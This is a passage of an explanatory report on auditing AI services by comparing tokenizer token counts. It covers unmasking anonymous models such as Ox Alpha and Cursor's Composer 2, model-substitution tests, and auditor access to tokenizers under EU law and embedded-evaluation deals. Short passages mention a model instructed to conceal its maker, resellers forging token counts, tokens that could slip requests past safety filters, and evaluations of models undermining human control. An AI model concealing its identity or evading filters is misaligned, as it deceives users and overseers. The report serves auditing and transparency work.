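### Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter from an anonymous developer. Users tried about 300 times to make the model reveal its maker and never got a credible answer. Some of them compared token counts instead. In February, davedean (2026) had tried the same approach on another anonymous model in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, reasoning that providers can't easily hide their tokenizers and rarely change them.

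Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of GLM, the model family of the Chinese company Zhipu. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a news item from before the model's identity was confirmed, lists this match as evidence that Zhipu made it, along with near-identical answers and similar handling of video. On 26 August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash and confirmed that it was Ox Alpha, TechNode reported. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) also confirms this.

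Xi then compared the counts recorded for the anonymous model with those of the public one:

| Text | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Longer text in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Longer text in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The 75 extra tokens may well have been a hidden instruction to stay anonymous. The public model readily says that it is GLM.

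Before the reveal, Xi had also compared Ox Alpha with models from other companies. On three short questions, both step-3.7-flash and GLM differed from Ox Alpha by 75 tokens each time. Over a set of 20 texts, GLM's difference stayed at 75, while step-3.7-flash's ranged from 69 to 77. An auditor who had used only the short questions could not have told which of the two was the better match.

The tokenizer couldn't show which GLM model Ox Alpha was, because the token counts for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both differed from Ox Alpha's by a constant 75. Xi then compared specifications on OpenRouter. Of 422 models, only three had the same context window, output limit and reasoning settings: GLM-5.3, an entry for the latest GLM model, and Ox Alpha itself. Xi reports that adding the types of input left only one match. But that match was probably Ox Alpha, because Ox Alpha was listed as accepting video and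 GLM-5.3 wasn't.

The right answer, GLM-5.3-Flash, wasn't on the list because Zhipu hadn't released it yet. It is also very different from its relatives in ways the tokenizer didn't show. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that it has 320 billion parameters, compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.2, and a different attention design.

Xi didn't publish a prediction before the reveal and relies on dated files instead. This isn't a serious weakness, because other people publicly reached the same conclusion about Zhipu.

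### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without saying that it was based on another company's model. Within hours, a developer called Fynn intercepted a request from the tool and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

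A name can be left over from an earlier experiment, so the tokenizer was a useful second check. The technology site KOCPC reported that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, tested Composer 2 and posted that its tokenizer was "completely consistent with our Kimi tokenizer". *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, gives the same account of the test.

Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base", as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company pretrained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, before reinforcement learning.

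Moonshot's official response was friendlier than Du's post. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The omission could still have mattered legally, because Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirements at first.

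Chelombitko and colleagues had this situation in mind, and the tokenizer did survive all of Cursor's additional training. But it was only supporting evidence, because the leaked name came first and also gave the version of Kimi.

### How much a match or a mismatch proves

The 58 models that Chelombitko and colleagues studied had only 13 distinct tokenizers. Going by the group sizes they list, a model picked at random shares its tokenizer with six or seven others. (The sizes add up to 60 instead of 58, so this is approximate.)

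Some of these models are modified versions of one another. Zephyr, for example, is a version of Mistral's 7B model and uses the same tokenizer. But Phi-3 uses Llama 2's tokenizer even though Microsoft trained the model itself, so an auditor who treated a matching tokenizer as proof would wrongly conclude that Phi-3 is Llama 2 under another name.

Mismatches can mislead too. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) measured how well token counts identify model families by sending 30 texts to pairs of models on OpenRouter, three times each. A pair's score is the share of texts for which the two models' counts differ by the most common amount. If the counts differ by 75 tokens on 27 of the 30 texts, the score is 0.9.

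In a first batch of 12 pairs, every pair from the same family scored at least 0.79 and every unrelated pair scored at most 0.53. Chen set the cutoff at 0.725 and applied it to 12 new pairs, but rate limits, missing token counts and account restrictions made six of them unusable. The test recognised only two of the four remaining same-family pairs. It was right about both unrelated pairs, but two pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare.

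One of the missed pairs, dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, scored 0.43. At least one unrelated pair in the first batch scored higher, so no cutoff would have sorted every pair correctly.

Chen couldn't determine whether the tokenizers, the frames or something else caused the misses. OpenRouter's routing is a plausible cause, because it can send requests for one model to several hosting companies, which may use different frames. In the first batch, two Qwen models scored anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0 on the same texts in different runs, and a tokenizer doesn't change between runs. An auditor can reduce this problem by sending every request to the same host, or by sending each text several times and discarding those with unstable counts, as Xi did.

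Xi's rule is stricter than Chen's because it requires the same difference for every remaining text. It should produce fewer false matches, but it could have rejected up to three of the six same-family pairs in Chen's first batch. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 would have passed because they had a perfect score in all three runs, which independently supports Xi's result for Ox Alpha.

A tokenizer mismatch is better evidence against a specific claim, such as "this service runs Kimi K2.5", than against a family connection, because developers sometimes change tokenizers between generations. For example, the tokenizers of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 would not match, even though both models come from the same company.

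### When the service changes its counts

A reseller can defeat the test by reporting false token counts. Xi simulated a service that claimed to run GLM-5.3 but ran a Kimi model and reported the counts GLM-5.3 would have given. These matched the real GLM-5.3's counts on every text, so the service passed. When the tokenizer is public, faking the counts takes little compute, because the reseller only has to run the tokenizer on each message.

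Xi caught the false service by asking which model it was and getting Kimi as the answer. This is a weak safeguard because anyone who forges token counts can also instruct the model not to name its maker, as Ox Alpha's developer successfully did.

The answer-length limit that Rando and Tramèr used on Claude 3 might be harder to fake. If an auditor asks the model to repeat a text and sets a limit of ten tokens, where the answer stops depends on the tokenizer of the model actually running. To fake it, the reseller would have to alter the answer as well as the token count.

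If nobody forges the token counts, regular testing can reveal that a service has switched models. Xi simulated a switch from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini, and the differences between the reported and expected counts went from zero on every text to between −7 and 23. A switch from GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.2 would have gone unnoticed.

### Tests that use the model's answers

Switching between models in the same family is a particular concern because it can save a provider a lot of money. Hoque and colleagues describe model substitution as serving a cheaper model than advertised. A company that advertises the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could serve the 8-billion version, or a compressed copy of the larger one. All of these have the same tokenizer, so an auditor has to study the answers instead.

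Hoque and colleagues cite the rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Such a test compares the service with a reference copy of the model that the auditor trusts. For each question, the auditor might collect one answer from the service and 99 from the reference copy, score all 100 in the same way, and rank them. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 100. Over 200 questions, about 20 of its answers should be in the bottom ten places. If 60 are, the service is not running the same model with the same settings.

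This can detect a smaller model from the same family, which token counts cannot. But it reacts to harmless differences, such as a hidden instruction that changes the model's style, whereas a fixed instruction only adds a constant to the token counts. The auditor also needs a reliable reference, which is easy to get for an open-weight model but not for a closed one.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much shorter answers. The auditor repeats trivial requests, such as one for a random number between 1 and 100, many times in four languages. Each answer takes only one output token, and the frequencies of the answers serve as a fingerprint because they differ between models. Bruckner found that the answers of one company's proprietary flagship were statistically indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Comparing the two models' token counts would be a good independent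 check.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Honest counts, and a tokenizer or service to compare with | A different tokenizer | A different model with the same tokenizer |
| Rank-based uniformity | Many answers from a trusted copy of the model | Changes in the answers, even within a family | Changes too small to affect the scores |
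| One-word answers | Repeated answers from both models | Different answer frequencies | Models with similar frequencies |

Tests that identify a model from its answers are often less stable than token counts. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that such tests are less reliable than inspecting a model's weights because the output is partly random. Xi saw this variation after sending the eight questions from LLMmap, an established identification tool, to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each. The answers varied for 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, and nothing in them reliably separated the two models. LLMmap's classifier was trained on models released before July 2024, so it would have been at a disadvantage here, but an auditor of current services has the same problem.

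That is also a reason for some caution about an audit Xi cites, in which 45.83 percent of LLMmap checks on unofficial resellers failed, because some of the failures could be errors by the tool. Where token counts are available, comparing them takes few requests and can show which resellers have the wrong tokenizer. Xi's whole audit of Ox Alpha took on the order of 100 requests and 10,000 input tokens.

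## What access to tokenizers could auditors be given?

A provider could let auditors check most claims about how its tokenizer works without publishing the whole file. Auditors could answer most research questions with an API that returned token boundaries, and a version number and hash would show when the tokenizer had changed. The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly require either. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much deeper access, but to study safety rather than to check tokenizers.

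### Why a provider might withhold a tokenizer

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A provider could give the same reasons for withholding its tokenizer, although Anthropic was not discussing tokenizers.

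The commercial argument is stronger. A merge list lets outsiders estimate how much of the tokenizer's training text was code and how much was in each language, which AI companies rarely disclose. These companies also take trade secrets seriously when dealing with auditors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish.

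OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer loses little by publishing its tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues estimated the language shares in the training data of GPT-4o's tokenizer in 2024, and OpenAI still released an extended version of that tokenizer with gpt-oss a year later. But the original file was already public, so this release revealed little more. Publishing a newly trained tokenizer would be a better test. The shares can also mislead a competitor, because a developer may train the tokenizer on a different data mixture from the model, as Meta did for Llama 3.

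Competitors copy published tokenizers, as Meta and the developer of ChatGLM did with OpenAI's. But this saves little work, because researchers can train a realistic tokenizer in a couple of minutes. Copying an unusual design, such as the one Land describes for Claude, may save more, because Anthropic may have run many experiments before choosing it. However, anyone can now read Land's description and try the same design. A competitor can also train a model on the text of Claude's answers without having the tokenizer.

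A published vocabulary also gives attackers a list of tokens to try. Some tokens in the old Claude file caused problems for Claude 2.1, and a token that a model misreads might help someone get a request past a safety filter. OpenAI and the developers of open-weight models have accepted this risk for years. A provider can reduce it by testing every token before release and training the model further on those that cause problems. This work could justify a short delay in publishing the vocabulary, but it hardly justifies keeping it secret permanently.

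Publishing a tokenizer might make it harder to change, because customers build the file into their software and forget about it. Developers were still downloading Anthropic's package for Claude 1 and 2 two years after the company moved to Claude 3. But developers who want to count Claude's tokens offline have no newer official file to switch to, which is a reason to publish one. OpenAI gives each encoding a name and lists the models that use it, so a program can load the right one.

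A company is less likely to mention that its tokenizer can embarrass it, as the Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary did, or help a publisher sue it for copying a website. These are also reasons for the public to want the file.

Keeping a tokenizer secret also protects its developer less than it used to. Land has already found enough of Claude's vocabulary to reproduce nearly all the recorded token counts, and a rival company could afford far more queries than Land. Outsiders still lack the complete vocabulary and the true token boundaries. Researchers need the boundaries to study arithmetic or watermarks, but a competitor can train its own tokenizer without them. Withholding the file therefore seems to hinder auditors more than rivals.

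### The case for publishing

Somide asks providers to publish the vocabulary with each model, or at least the fertility for each language. Developers can already send the same text in two languages to Anthropic's free endpoint and compare the token counts. Somide therefore overstates the problem in saying that an African developer who uses Claude can't know whether prompts in Yoruba or Amharic need 1.5 or 7 times as many tokens as prompts in English. Published fertility figures would save developers from running this test, but they wouldn't give outsiders any new information.

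The request for the vocabulary itself is better justified. Auditors could see whether a tokenizer has entries for whole Ethiopic letters or common Zulu word endings, and suggest what to add to the next one. Somide estimates that adding 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for African scripts and word endings could lower the premium for N'Ko from about 8.6 to 2 or 3, though this is a projection rather than an experimental result.

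Auditors would need to know more than the size of a vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary is 72 percent larger than that of Alibaba's Qwen 3, yet N'Ko has a premium of 8.73 with Gemma 4 and 5.96 with Qwen 3. Somide infers that Qwen 3's vocabulary covers at least part of the N'Ko script.

robkop, who built the tool that is meant to show Claude's real token boundaries, is more concerned about losing what researchers have now. In the announcement, robkop worried about "the ability to do independent research once it's fully closed off" and hoped for more public tokenizers from leading companies. The risk is real for work on Claude that depends on boundaries, such as Desyatirikov's search for a watermark. Other research would continue, because open-weight models come with their tokenizers. Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep offering token counts, which customers need to predict costs and stay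 within the context window.

Customers have little leverage to demand more than that because, as Artola Velasco and colleagues point out, providers set the pricing rules on their own. Unless providers choose to disclose more, regulators would have to pressure them to do so.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare three main documents. The Act doesn't list the tokenizer as a required item in any of them:

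| Document | Who receives it | Contents closest to the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, main design choices, training data, format of inputs and outputs |
| Information for integrators | Companies that build the model into their own products | Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs |
| Summary of training content | The public | Main sources of the model's training data |

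A regulator could reasonably treat the tokenizer as a design choice or part of the input format. But a provider could describe its design choices and input format in general terms without disclosing the tokenizer's vocabulary.

The information for integrators includes the maximum size of the input, such as the context window, but when that limit is in tokens, integrators can still lack what they need to work out how much text will fit. Somide calculates that with OpenAI's o200k_base, 128,000 tokens hold about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic.

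The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its documentation form lists which information is for the AI Office, for national authorities and for integrators, but has no separate entry for the tokenizer.

In the European Commission's template for the public summary, providers report the size of their text data in broad ranges, which they can state in tokens, and list the internet domains from which they collected the most content. Both items concern the model's training data, so if a tokenizer was trained on a different collection of text, the provider could argue that the summary needn't cover that collection.

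The authorities have to keep trade secrets confidential, so they can't simply pass on the technical documentation. Independent researchers therefore get only the public summary.

The Commission could probably obtain the tokenizer itself. It can evaluate a model if the documentation isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. For the evaluation, it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts. An outside researcher could see the tokenizer this way, but only as part of the Commission's evaluation.

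### What embedded evaluators can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send queries and read the answers. Queries show how a system behaves on the inputs auditors think to try. They don't let auditors study one component separately, and they give little help in finding the cause of a failure.

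Desyatirikov could not tell from token counts whether Claude's tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right, but an auditor with the tokenizer file could check this immediately.

Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the model's weights and internal computations, and to code, documentation and training data. To protect secrets, auditors could work through a controlled interface, in a secure location or under a legal agreement.

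Some companies began to offer access of this kind in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including information about model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

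The terms that Сизов quotes don't mention tokenizers. METR's researchers can probably see Claude's tokens if Anthropic's internal tools display them, but they may not be allowed to publish them. A tokenizer isn't usually considered part of a model's architecture, but its vocabulary size determines the size of parts of the model, so Anthropic could argue that the redaction category covers it.

METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers couldn't judge that evidence.

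A tokenizer audit would suffer less from this problem. Much of METR's redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, whereas a tokenizer with fixed rules always splits the same text in the same way. An evaluator could choose 1,000 past requests at random, run the real tokenizer on the inputs, and publish only the number of bills that didn't match, which would reveal nothing about the vocabulary. If all of them matched, the evaluator could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below about 0.3 percent.

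OpenAI's program is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment.

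According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives assessors internal resources such as model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. Tokenizers aren't listed, but an assessor who runs a checkpoint on text has to use one. Goodfire's work probably involves tokenizers too, because it analyses the internals of models, which process text token by token.

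Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms and doesn't mention tokenizers. Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models for six weeks, starting in early December. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted findings.

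Transluce will also see the models' raw reasoning, which auditors of hidden reasoning tokens lack. For a model with a published tokenizer, Transluce could roughly compare the length of the reasoning with the number of tokens reported. But its task is to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project with a similar focus, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Neither project includes a check of customers' bills.

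Such a check would need more than the tokenizer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for employee-equivalent access partly on the grounds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Billing is similar, because a correct tokenizer doesn't help a customer if the software that adds up the charges is wrong.

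Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Future agreements and standards could include access to the tokenizer and a sample of billing records, which would be a small request compared with the access METR already has.

### Comparing the options

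Providers could offer auditors several kinds of access, separately or together:

| Option | What an auditor could verify | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the complete file | How the tokenizer splits any text, even offline | The vocabulary and, for BPE, the approximate mix of training text |
| Publish the vocabulary without the merge order | Which strings are tokens | The vocabulary, including rare tokens that may point to sources |
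| Return token boundaries through an API | How the tokenizer splits any text the auditor sends | Much of the vocabulary, gradually |
| Publish a version number and hash | Whether the provider has declared a change | Almost nothing |
| Give confidential access | Anything the file shows, and bills if the agreement includes them | The file, but only to chosen evaluators |
| Disclose the tokenizer's training mixture | Very little without the file | The mix of languages and code |

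Publishing the complete tokenizer file is best for auditors. They can use it on confidential documents, repeat old studies after the provider has retired the model, and check each other's work. They still need to compare its token counts with the provider's, because the service may not use the published file.

Leaving out the merge order would make it harder to estimate the mix of languages, but for an ordinary BPE tokenizer it would also prevent auditors from reproducing the exact segmentation. The order would not stay completely secret if the provider also offered token counts. Suppose AB, BC and CD are tokens, but ABC, BCD and ABCD are not. If the tokenizer merges B and C before the other pairs, ABCD becomes three tokens (A, BC and D). Otherwise it becomes two (AB and CD). An auditor could therefore tell from a single count whether BC came first, and could recover part of the merge list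 from many such tests.

Claude may not have this problem. If its tokenizer simply splits text into the fewest possible tokens, Anthropic could publish an unordered vocabulary with the rules for rewriting text and breaking ties. Auditors could then reproduce every split exactly without having a merge order to exploit. They could still test the vocabulary for rare strings from particular websites, because those tests don't depend on the order.

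An API that returns token boundaries would settle the questions about digits and capitals, and Google already offers one for Gemini. Outsiders could also use it to collect the vocabulary much faster than they can with counts, which require testing one candidate string at a time. A list of boundaries would reveal every ordinary token in a text at once. A provider that wanted to reveal less could limit the number of requests and leave out the token numbers, which often follow the order in which BPE created the tokens. But auditors would have to send their texts to the provider, which rules out some confidential material.

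A provider could publish a version number and hash for its tokenizer with almost no effort. The hash would let anyone see when the tokenizer changes, but nobody could reconstruct the file from it. OpenAI could use one to confirm whether GPT-6 has the same tokenizer as GPT-5. The message frame needs its own version number because it can change while the tokenizer stays the same, as appears to have happened between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A hash is only the provider's claim about what it runs, but an evaluator with confidential access could compare it with the file on the provider's servers and publish the result.

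Disclosing the training mixture is the least attractive compromise. It gives competitors the information a provider might want to protect, and auditors can't verify it properly without a merge list, which would make the disclosure largely unnecessary.

A provider that won't publish its tokenizer could offer token boundaries without token numbers, along with version numbers and hashes for both the tokenizer and the message frame. This would serve most research on how a model reads text. It would not help check bills for hidden reasoning, because customers don't have the reasoning text to send. Checking those bills requires either confidential access to the provider's records or technical evidence such as attested hardware or cryptographic proofs.
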